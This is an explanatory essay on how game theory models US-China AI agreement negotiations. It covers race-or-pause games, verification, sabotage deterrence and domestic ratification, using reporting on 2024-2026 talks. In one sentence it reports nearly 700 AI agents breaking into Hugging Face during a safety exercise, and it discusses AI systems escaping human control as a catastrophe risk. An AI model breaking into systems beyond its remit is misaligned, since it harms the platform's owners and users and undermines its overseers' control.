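# Modelling the motives of domestic decision-makers in US-China AI treaty negotiations

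## Who decides on a US-China AI agreement, and what is being negotiated?

US and Chinese officials have held talks about artificial intelligence (AI) on and off since May 2024. Most of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are American or Chinese, so a rule about those systems would achieve little unless it held in both countries. Researchers who want to predict whether the talks could end in an agreement often use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The parties making the choices are called players, and the modeller gives each player a payoff for every possible outcome, which is a number for how much the player values that outcome. A player's outside option is what it gets if the talks fail. A player who is free to refuse will accept a deal only if it is worth more than the outside option.

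On the American side, a president signs a US-China AI agreement, officials work out its terms, members of Congress may have to vote on it, and company executives may have to change how they run their laboratories. These people do not all value the same outcomes, and each has their own outside option. Many models of such an agreement leave out these differences and have just two players, the United States and China. They make the unitary-actor assumption, which treats a state as one player with one consistent set of preferences.

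In a hypothetical example, an agreement to limit AI development is worth 6 to the United States and no agreement is worth 4, so a model with a single American player predicts that the United States will sign. If the model instead has three American players, the president might value the agreement at 5 and no agreement at 3, a senator might value them at 4 and 5, and the head of an AI company at 2 and 6. The agreement is still good for the country, but only the president wants it. Whether it happens depends on whose consent it needs, which can't be worked out from the national payoffs.

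One defence of treating a government as a single player is that governments settle many of their disagreements before they act. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent plays down his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over selling AI chips to China and says that officials are "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". If that were literally true, at least the executive branch could be modelled as one player.

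The events of November 2026 are harder to interpret. Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China and Bessent has been more hawkish, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report. Yet Lutnick's own department tightened the chip rules on 16 November, three days before President Donald Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. The Treasury and the State Department had helped to draft the new curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The administration may have had one plan, or Lutnick may have lost an argument, and it is impossible to tell which from the rule alone. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told the newspaper that Xi's team should now negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier parts of Trump's team, advice that assumes the American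 side is divided.

### The people on the American side

Trump meets Xi and decides what the United States will offer. Bessent leads the US side of the AI talks, opposite the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the staff of the National Security Council, the president's advisers on foreign and defence policy, handle diplomacy and security. Lutnick's Commerce Department writes the export rules for chips. Congress can pass laws that bind AI companies, and the Senate votes on treaties.

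The decision-makers also include company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta run laboratories that would have to implement any limit on development. Jensen Huang attended the 2026 summits in Beijing and Washington as chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, and resigned in November.

### What people mean by an AI agreement

Journalists and officials use the word "agreement" for arrangements that ask very different things of these people.

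The least demanding option is a dialogue, in which officials meet and compare their views of the risks. Both leaders have to allow it and both teams have to attend, but Congress doesn't have to vote and companies don't have to change anything. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the US broadcaster VOA that this "risk conversation" was the most realistic short-term goal.

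An incident channel is a line on which one government warns the other that an AI system has done something dangerous. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government must first have a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, he said, and they probably need dedicated technical staff.

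Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an autonomous agent (a program that pursues a task without step-by-step instructions) breaking into computers in either country. There was a precedent in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks, and says both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

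So a warning would start with an engineer or executive at a company, and only later reach an agency and perhaps the president. In May 2026 Bessent told CNBC, in an interview that Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reproduces, that "everything has been voluntary by the companies" in their safety work with the government. If that remained so, the government could pass on only what executives chose to disclose. Congress could change this by making reports compulsory. Triolo also thinks the channel's durability depends on how well it protects sensitive information. A rival can learn a lot about how a system works from an honest account of how it failed.

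Shared testing practice would have officials and technical experts exchange methods for examining a model before its release. Exchanging methods is fairly easy, but getting developers to use them requires a law, a condition attached to government business, or the developers' own consent. Gilad Abiri's opinion column in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

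The most far-reaching option is verified limits on development, under which each side would stop or cap some kinds of AI work and have some means of checking that the other had done so. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed a route to verified commitments when he addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026. He wanted governments to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then set up a global alert system.

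Nearly everyone has to act for verified limits to work. The president has to sign. Companies have to change their plans and, under most schemes, let somebody inspect their computing centres or records. Agencies have to enforce the rules at home, and Congress would probably have to fund the work and give them the authority. A formal treaty also needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, though a president can make an executive agreement without one. The company head in the made-up example could ignore a dialogue, but could seriously damage this kind of deal by refusing to cooperate. Compliance by Chinese officials and firms matters just as much.

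### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the science ministry, the internet regulator and other agencies. Geopolitechs takes these choices of lead agency as a sign that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, while the United States saw them as a specialised channel for AI risk. The Americans raised misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to export controls on chips. The two sides issued no joint statement and agreed on no project.

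Six months later, at the November 2024 summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement covered only that military use and did not restrict what either country's companies could build.

After Trump returned to office, the two governments focused more on chips and computing power. They took up AI risk again when he visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then. But Bessent had told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", meaning groups such as terrorists and criminals.

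By September, the Treasury had taken over the lead in the talks on the American side. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that Bessent and He had discussed AI in New York during trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI. It was the first under the May 2026 arrangement, but the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva two years before that arrangement. Bessent said the US had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security.

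A model that treats each country as a single player leaves out the change of negotiators. The officials who now handle AI also handle tariffs and farm purchases, so they can in principle exchange a concession on one issue for a concession on another. The AI specialists of 2024 had much less room to do this. The current negotiators may also neglect the AI talks when trade negotiations get difficult.

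Xi's visit to Washington ended on 25 September with an eight-point consensus. According to Mint, it included a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a further round of talks in November. Trump had said the day before that he wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is". His administration now calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording.

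Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought these limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because the United States is ahead in AI while China is near enough to believe it can catch up. This argument about two countries in a race could well be right, but it doesn't explain why some arrangements are agreed and others are not. Explaining that requires knowing who was involved in the decisions.

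Bessent described the plan for November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said both sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) gives this account of his prepared remarks. *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report from Phoenix Television's 凤凰网, also mentions an alert channel and an exchange on testing standards. An exchange of practices would not require either government to act on what it learned.

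### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the second day of the two-day APEC leaders' meeting there. Their most specific reported understanding on AI concerned its military use. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.

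Evidence for this understanding is thin. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, it appears in no written statement from the talks. In the Xinhua account carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. That is compatible with what Bessent described, but the Chinese Foreign Ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the practical question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or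 how anyone would monitor it.

The Shenzhen understanding covers many more weapons than the Lima statement of 2024, but much less of it is written down. Officers and defence officials in both countries would have to turn it into orders. Even a strict version would govern only how armies use AI, so laboratories could still build more capable systems.

Trump spoke more broadly at a press conference on 20 November, saying that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ noted that he did not say what these would require or when the two sides would negotiate them. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) cites Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, who thinks the American side wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. Guardrails of that kind might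 consist of warnings and tests, with no cap on development.

Less is certain about the separate November exchange between officials. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date, and that their teams were settling the agenda and list of participants within the trade-consultation process. On 24 November, Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month. Whether the teams met on the 27th is unconfirmed, but this does not mean that either side cancelled the meeting.

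As of early December 2026, none of the announced US-China arrangements limits AI development. The two governments have a dialogue and have agreed on an incident channel, but they have published no rules for when to use it. They have also said they intend to compare testing methods, and they have an unwritten understanding about military decisions. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to decide what happens to a tariff truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

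## What do models find when each country is a single player?

In the simplest two-player model, each state either races to build the most advanced AI or pauses. Whether a deal is possible in such a game, or even necessary, depends mostly on how bad a catastrophe would be and who can reduce the risk of one.

### A race-or-pause game

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Winning the race is worth 100 to a state, and losing it is worth 0. If both states pause, each gets 40. A catastrophe, such as losing control of a powerful AI system, lowers each state's payoff by L, whichever state caused it.

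If both states race, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.2. Without one, each state has a 0.5 chance of winning, which is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40, so each gets 40 − 0.2L. If only one state races, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.1. The state that races wins unless there is a catastrophe, so it gets 90 − 0.1L. The state that pauses wins nothing but faces the same risk of catastrophe, so it gets −0.1L.

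| Outcome | Payoff to a state | L = 200 | L = 450 | L = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Both race | 40 − 0.2L | 0 | −50 | −80 |
| It races, the other pauses | 90 − 0.1L | 70 | 45 | 30 |
| It pauses, the other races | −0.1L | −20 | −45 | −60 |

Each state compares racing with pausing for each choice the other might make. If the other state pauses, racing is worth 90 − 0.1L and pausing is worth 40, so racing is better when L is below 500. If the other state races, racing is worth 40 − 0.2L and pausing is worth −0.1L, so racing is better when L is below 400.

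So when L is below 400, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects questioned separately by the police. Each does better by betraying the other, but both would be better off if both kept silent. At L = 200, each state gets 0 if both race and 40 if both pause. Promising to pause doesn't remove the incentive to race, because a state that breaks the promise while the other keeps it gets 70.

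When L is between 400 and 500, each state wants to race if the other pauses and to pause if the other races. This game is called chicken, and it has two stable outcomes, each with one state racing and the other pausing. Both states want to be the racer, since at L = 450 the racer gets 45 and the other state gets −45. So each has a reason to appear committed to racing whatever the other does.

Above 500, each state pauses whatever the other does. A treaty is unnecessary here, at least if both governments see the danger correctly.

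In the game, a state that cheats on a mutual pause gains 50 − 0.1L, which is 30 when L is 200 and only 5 when L is 450. An agreement's inspections and penalties have to cancel that gain, so they can be much weaker when the catastrophe is worse.

### RAND's model

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, presents a game of this kind. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

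The players are two identical countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to reducing risk. Neither option is a pause, and exactly one country develops AGI whatever they choose. That country gets a payoff A, and the other gets a payoff B from using the technology later. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, each loses c because of the extra danger.

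A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If it is less than c, the game is a coordination game with two stable outcomes. Either both countries keep to the baseline, which they both prefer, or both accelerate.

The difference is clearer with invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.25 for x, which make accelerating alone worth an extra 20. Two countries at the baseline get 60 each. If c is 10, a country that accelerates alone gets 70, so the baseline agreement fails. If c is 30, it gets only 50 and would rather keep to the agreement. But if its rival has already accelerated, the country gets 10 at the baseline and 30 if it accelerates too, so it accelerates.

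This last result holds however large c is, because once the rival has accelerated, a country incurs c whatever it does and can only affect its chance of being first. Abraham and colleagues conclude that even when the dangers are great enough to make cooperation attractive, the two countries need ways to share information and verify each other's commitments. Without them, suspicion that the other side is accelerating is enough to restart the race.

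They also wrote a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round. Until it arrives, each country earns something from ordinary progress in AI. Cooperation can now survive even where the one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma. But if the countries can't react to each other, it survives only if a country earns more per round when both are cautious than when it accelerates alone. With the values above and c at 10, the difference must be at least 10 if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, and at least about 1.1 if it has a 10% chance. This condition is hard to meet, since one would normally expect faster development to bring in more money in the short run.

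Two countries are more easily kept cautious if each can punish the other. For example, both could keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both would accelerate for good. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, this threat is enough to keep both cautious as long as each benefits more from ordinary progress when both are cautious than when both are racing. The threat works only if each country can detect what the other is doing.

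### The argument for a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It examines whether a moratorium on artificial superintelligence could serve a state's interests even if its rival kept developing it. Artificial superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant field.

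Roussel and colleagues model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which can race or pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance that its system gets out of control. Pausing avoids this risk but slows the state down. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is a loss of C for both states. Unlike some earlier models, this one allows C to be greater than 1, so the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the benefit of any victory.

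Pausing here resembles slow and very careful development more than a ban. In the formulas, somebody wins even when both states pause, and a state that pauses alone can still win.

The model has four possible "worlds", depending on C and on the gap between the two states. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to pause, as in RAND's coordination game. In Safe Harmony, both pause because no prize is worth the danger. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

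The appendix gives formulas for the borders between these worlds. Two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with little technological uncertainty (σ = 0.1) both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the Trust world, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage (W) falls to 0.7, the borders drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. If uncertainty doubles instead, they drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then improves a state's chances less.

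A lead makes the two states behave differently. If the frontrunner is ahead by 0.2 on the model's scale, again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the Subversion world arises when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. In that world, the frontrunner will probably win anyway and has no reason to take risks, but the laggard can win only by taking them. For the United States, which is ahead, its own willingness to pause would therefore be weak evidence of China's.

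Roussel and colleagues do not measure C. They think the room for a moratorium is limited, but argue that it is growing because people increasingly worry about losing control of AI. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which over 30,000 people signed, and a poll that year in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain.

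This shows that concern has spread from researchers to the public and to some governments, but not that any government puts C above 1.6 or any other number. The polls cover Americans, whose worries may have little effect on Chinese policy. An executive order is one president's decision, so it is weak evidence of what "the United States" will want a few years later.

### Why the models disagree

In both models, restraint is stable within a certain range if each side trusts the other. The models differ most on whether a state can make itself safer by holding back while its rival races.

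In RAND's model, a country can't reduce the danger by pausing alone, because a single accelerating country brings the full cost c and a second adds nothing to it. In the moratorium model it can, because the danger depends on which state wins. If two states are equal in the winner-takes-all case with little uncertainty, and one pauses while the other races, the one that paused still wins about 18% of the time, and it wins safely. Its pause therefore reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. A state that fears the catastrophe enough will give up much of its chance of winning for that reduction.

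Changing this one assumption in the race-or-pause game has the same effect. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is 0.2 if one or both states race. A lone racer now gets 80 − 0.2L, the state that paused gets −0.2L, and two racers still get 40 − 0.2L each. If one state races, the other gains 40 by racing too, whatever L is. A mutual pause is stable once L is above 200. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when L is below 200 and a coordination game when it is above. There is no longer a range in which each state does the opposite of the other, or one in which each pauses whatever the other does.

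Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their model's limitations, and say that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. Whether they are is a technical question that game theory can't settle. If one careless project is enough to cause the disaster, a country gains little safety from holding back alone. If each careless project adds its own risk, or a careful project can finish first and make the others harmless, then restraint by one country does reduce the danger.

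Other modellers get different games by choosing different payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out catastrophe, so a state that slows down for safety always loses security if its rival keeps going, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is so dangerous that a rational state would prefer a mutual halt even to winning. They call this game a trust dilemma, and it has the same two stable outcomes as RAND's coordination game.

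The pattern also appears when players can adjust their speed continuously. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that low risk leads only to racing, moderate risk allows either racing or restraint, and high risk rules out unrestrained racing. Their players are two profit-maximising firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

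*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how much inspection a pause between two countries would need. In the main example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and succeeds, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but monitoring can change the result. A country caught cheating ends up in the race and gets 1.0, so a 32% chance of catching it in time is enough to make cheating worth no more, on average, than the 2.5 from complying.

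The pause doesn't last, however, because computing power keeps growing while development is on hold. A country that cheated could catch up faster in the second year than in the first, so inspectors would have to detect the cheating sooner. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. If it cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, neither country would sign. These results follow from assumed national payoffs, and Gan says no evidence guides the values given to strategic control and to a country's other interests.

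### Deterrence by sabotage

Two states might also hold each other back without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and compare it to nuclear deterrence in the Cold War. If one state came close to building superintelligence, its rival could disable the project by covert sabotage, an open cyberattack or, as a last resort, a physical attack. A state that expects this has much less reason to start such a project. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that MAIM may soon exist between major powers, and that they are not advocating attacks.

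In the race-or-pause game with L at 200, a lone racer gets 70 and a mutual pause is worth 40. If a disabled project leaves the racer with nothing, racing is worth less than a mutual pause once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds three in seven, or about 43%. This calculation leaves out the risk that sabotage starts a war.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider deterrence a promising alternative to racing, but they take seriously the possibility that AI projects could become very hard to sabotage. They write that this would leave only the threat of ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that, for deterrence to work, security at the main projects would have to be good enough to keep the technology from non-state actors but weak enough for a rival state to see the projects' progress and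 interfere with it. There is no obvious reason for security to settle at that level, and the companies running the projects may have their own views about it.

MAIM has the same two national players as the other models. Its central number, the chance that a state would carry out its threat, is a guess about what a few people would do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists whether world leaders would pursue aggressive sabotage as an open question. An American president would have to order an attack on a nuclear-armed country's property, probably on uncertain intelligence. Advisers who agreed about the national interest could still disagree about whether to give that order.

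### What the single player leaves out

It makes sense to start with one player per country because the model then needs few payoffs. If two states each have two choices, there are four outcomes and eight payoffs to fill in, or only four payoffs if the states are alike. If China remains one player but a president, a senator and a company head act for the United States, each with two choices, there are 16 outcomes and 64 payoffs. Nobody knows most of these payoffs, and a modeller who can choose them freely can get almost any result.

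A small model also makes disagreements easier to locate, because someone who disputes RAND's conclusion can say whether they doubt its assumptions about the prize, the danger or the effect of accelerating. The model distinguishes dangers caused by the technology itself from those caused by the countries' incentives, which an agreement could change.

The assumption is also fairly realistic for the worst outcomes. A catastrophe that kills a large part of the population would be terrible for the president, the senator and the company head. If they all put L above 500 in the race-or-pause game, they all want to pause, so the model loses no accuracy by treating them as one player. It also loses none if they all put L below 400.

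Treating a country as a single player becomes a problem when its decision-makers are on different sides of a threshold. Suppose the president puts L at 600, the company head puts it at 300, and they agree on everything else. Whatever China did, the president would pause and the company head would race. Averaging the two values gives an L of 450, at which the United States races if China pauses and pauses if China races. Neither American would choose that strategy. The United States pauses if the president can make the company stop, and races otherwise. Some later models express this kind of difference as actor bias, which is a person's share of the nation's gains divided by their share of its losses.

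RAND's model also assumes that companies follow the national priorities their governments set. Bessent's remark that the companies' safety work was voluntary suggests that this assumption did not describe the United States well. It may fit China better, but that would need evidence too. Each state in RAND's game knows exactly what the other wants, whereas American negotiators have to guess how Chinese leaders weigh the danger.

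Roussel and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their list of limitations, where they call it "nested games". They write that policy results from the actions of many people inside each nation, who are also playing games against one another. Their example is the American electoral cycle. The party in power wants to win the next presidential election, at most four years away, so it may choose policies that go against the country's long-term interests. A moratorium could hurt the economy before that election but prevent a disaster ten years after it. Because the model has no elections, it could show that a moratorium was in the American national interest even when no president would find it worth signing.

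## How do models represent the interests of people inside a country?

A model with several players per country has to describe what each player can block and what each wants. Political scientists have mostly studied these two problems separately. In some of their models, a leader negotiates abroad, but the deal fails unless certain people at home accept it. Others focus on the leader's personal interests, since a leader's share of a risky policy's benefits may be larger or smaller than his or her share of its costs.

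### Deals that need approval at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988), the standard account of approval, begins with an economic summit held in Bonn in 1978. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed there to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of national output. Japan's prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, pledged new efforts to reach 7% growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to end controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The three governments kept nearly all of these commitments.

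A minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but could not win the argument at home. Officials in Schmidt's office favoured a stimulus, while the Finance Ministry and the leaders of the central bank opposed it. Schmidt acted reluctant in public and let the other countries' leaders push him into the stimulus. American negotiators sometimes asked their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder on oil imports. In a model with one player per country, nobody would have a reason to make such a request.

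Putnam describes negotiations like this as two-level games, in which leaders bargain with each other while each also needs approval at home. He calls this approval ratification, and uses the word for any decision needed to endorse a deal or carry it out, whether or not there is a formal vote. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. A trade union can withhold ratification of an austerity programme by refusing to cooperate with it. An AI company that refused to change its training plans would also be withholding ratification.

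A country's win-set is the set of deals that the people whose approval is needed would accept over no deal. A deal they would like better is irrelevant if the other country hasn't agreed to it. If these people would lose little when talks fail, they therefore tend to accept fewer deals, which makes the win-set smaller.

For example, suppose the strictness of an AI agreement runs from 0 (no restrictions) to 100 (a complete halt to development). The ranges below are invented. The pivotal senator is the one whose vote decides whether a treaty gets its two-thirds majority.

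| | Least strict | Most strict |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing would accept | 30 | 60 |
| The president would accept | 20 | 70 |
| The pivotal senator would accept | 10 | 40 |
| A treaty is possible | 30 | 40 |
| An executive agreement is possible | 30 | 60 |

A treaty has to suit all three, so it can only fall between 30 and 40. An executive agreement doesn't need the senator's approval, so it can fall between 30 and 60.

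If the senator's ceiling drops to 25, no treaty is possible, because Beijing won't go below 30. The two leaders could still make an executive agreement, since both would accept anything from 30 to 60. A modeller who uses a single American range has to choose between the president's, which predicts a treaty the Senate would reject, and the senator's, which rules out an executive agreement the president could sign.

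An executive agreement avoids the Senate vote but may still need ratification in Putnam's broader sense. If the companies carrying it out would tolerate nothing stricter than 35, an agreement at 50 could be signed but would change very little in their laboratories. The workable deals therefore run from 30 to 35.

These ranges can move during the talks. Carter's staff offered wavering senators public works projects to win their votes for the Panama Canal Treaty. The other country can also win votes. The American officials who handle the AI talks also handle farm purchases, so China could promise to buy crops from the pivotal senator's state. If that raised the senator's ceiling from 25 to 35, treaties between 30 and 35 would become possible again. Putnam argues that negotiators should judge such a concession by how much it helps ratification rather than by its value to the whole country. A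 larger purchase from a state whose senators already support the treaty would win no votes.

Foreign pressure can also lower the ceiling on what a country will accept. Putnam thinks such pressure helps more often than it hurts, partly because governments avoid applying it when they expect a backlash. But he suggests that a backlash is more likely when the public sees the foreign government as an adversary, as many Americans see China's. If Beijing campaigned openly for limits on American AI companies, it could make those limits harder to get through the Senate.

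A government with divided supporters can have more room to negotiate than one with united supporters. In one of Putnam's examples, 45% of people would accept only deal A, 45% would accept only deal B, and 10% would accept either. Each deal has 55% support, so under majority rule the negotiator can sign whichever one the other country prefers. If instead 90% would accept only A and 10% would accept either, A is the only deal that can pass. Under a two-thirds rule, however, neither deal would pass in the divided country, while A would still pass in the united one.

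### When a constraint at home helps a negotiator

The senator in the strictness example reduces the number of possible treaties, but might also get the president a better one. The economist Thomas Schelling made the general argument in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), three decades before Putnam. He imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet and can't get it cancelled has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

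Schelling thought a legislature could have the same effect as the bet. If American negotiators are free to make the best deal they can, the other side may expect them to concede rather than let the talks fail. But if Congress has set limits by law and will not meet again in time to change them, the negotiators can't concede, and the other side knows it. The Carter administration used this argument when it warned Panama's negotiators that the canal treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators.

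A constraint helps a negotiator only if it rules out deals that the negotiator also wants to avoid. In the strictness example, suppose the president prefers a deal at 30, Beijing prefers 60, and they always settle in the middle of the available range. An executive agreement would be at 45. A treaty would be at 35, because the senator rules out everything above 40, so the president gains from needing the Senate. If instead the president prefers 60 and Beijing prefers 30, the same senator still moves the deal from 45 to 35, but the president is worse off.

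Schelling also noted that if both sides bind themselves to incompatible positions, there is no deal, and that a constraint works only if the other side can see it. He added that a democratic and a totalitarian government may differ in their ability to let public opinion bind them. Putnam later argued more directly that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship can't easily claim that people at home would reject a bad deal. Chinese negotiators may therefore find it harder than American ones to use domestic constraints as leverage, even if Xi does have to satisfy other people in the leadership.

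Later researchers built mathematical models to find out when Schelling's claim holds. *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (Iida, 1993) finds that the answer depends on who is uncertain about what. If there is no uncertainty, or if the only uncertainty is between the two countries, a constraint may or may not improve a negotiator's bargaining position, but it doesn't make ratification difficult. If there is uncertainty inside a country, ratification can fail, though the constrained negotiator may still do better on average than an unconstrained one.

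Most early models put domestic constraints on only one negotiator. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) put them on both. When one negotiator has a high constraint and the other a low or medium one, the first gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, and the second gets a worse one. If the negotiators don't know each other's constraints, the reverse can happen, and long delays can leave both sides worse off than they would have been without constraints. The hidden-information version is probably closer to the AI talks, because American and Chinese officials know little about what the other side's domestic critics would accept.

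The effect of needing legislators to ratify a deal also depends on whether they and the executive answer to the same voters. In Tarar's model (*Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining*, 2005), an executive elected by the whole country benefits from this constraint. An executive whose voters differ from the legislators' can lose from it, as can happen in a coalition government whose parties have opposing supporters. An American president formally belongs in the first group, but one who cares mainly about a single party's voters may be closer to the second when the decisive senator comes from the other party.

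Leaders can also constrain themselves by making public promises that would be embarrassing to break. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2005), in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, find that such promises give a negotiator leverage if backing down would hurt that negotiator at home. But if backing down would hurt both negotiators about equally, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which each has a reason to make ambitious promises, although both would do better if neither did. Elections can also turn a hard-line reputation into a handicap. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) analyses voters who choose between candidates by looking ahead to what each would do in office. It concludes that a hawk's bargaining advantage can then lead the hawk to reject deals that would benefit both countries, and in extreme cases to accept worse deals than a dove would.

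Some evidence from actual negotiations supports Schelling. Meunier and her co-authors attribute the European Union's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to the constraints that EU institutions place on its negotiators. Trade talks are a favourable case, though, because the two sides are bargaining over the terms of a relationship that both want to continue.

Humphreys defends the claim more generally in *Strategic Ratification*. He thinks earlier models made the people who ratify a deal too passive. He agrees with earlier work that "anything can happen" when ratifiers can only accept or reject a final offer, since they can help or hurt either negotiator, or both. In his own model, negotiators return to the table after a rejection, so a ratifier can turn down an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one. The need for ratification then consistently helps the negotiator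 who faces it, except when the negotiators are very impatient and the benefits are hard to divide.

This result may not carry over to a strict AI agreement, because Humphreys assumes that everyone, including the ratifier, considers permanent disagreement the worst outcome. A senator who prefers no AI agreement to any that Beijing would accept does not fit that assumption, and neither does a company head who expects to win the AI race.

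### Cheating and failing to deliver

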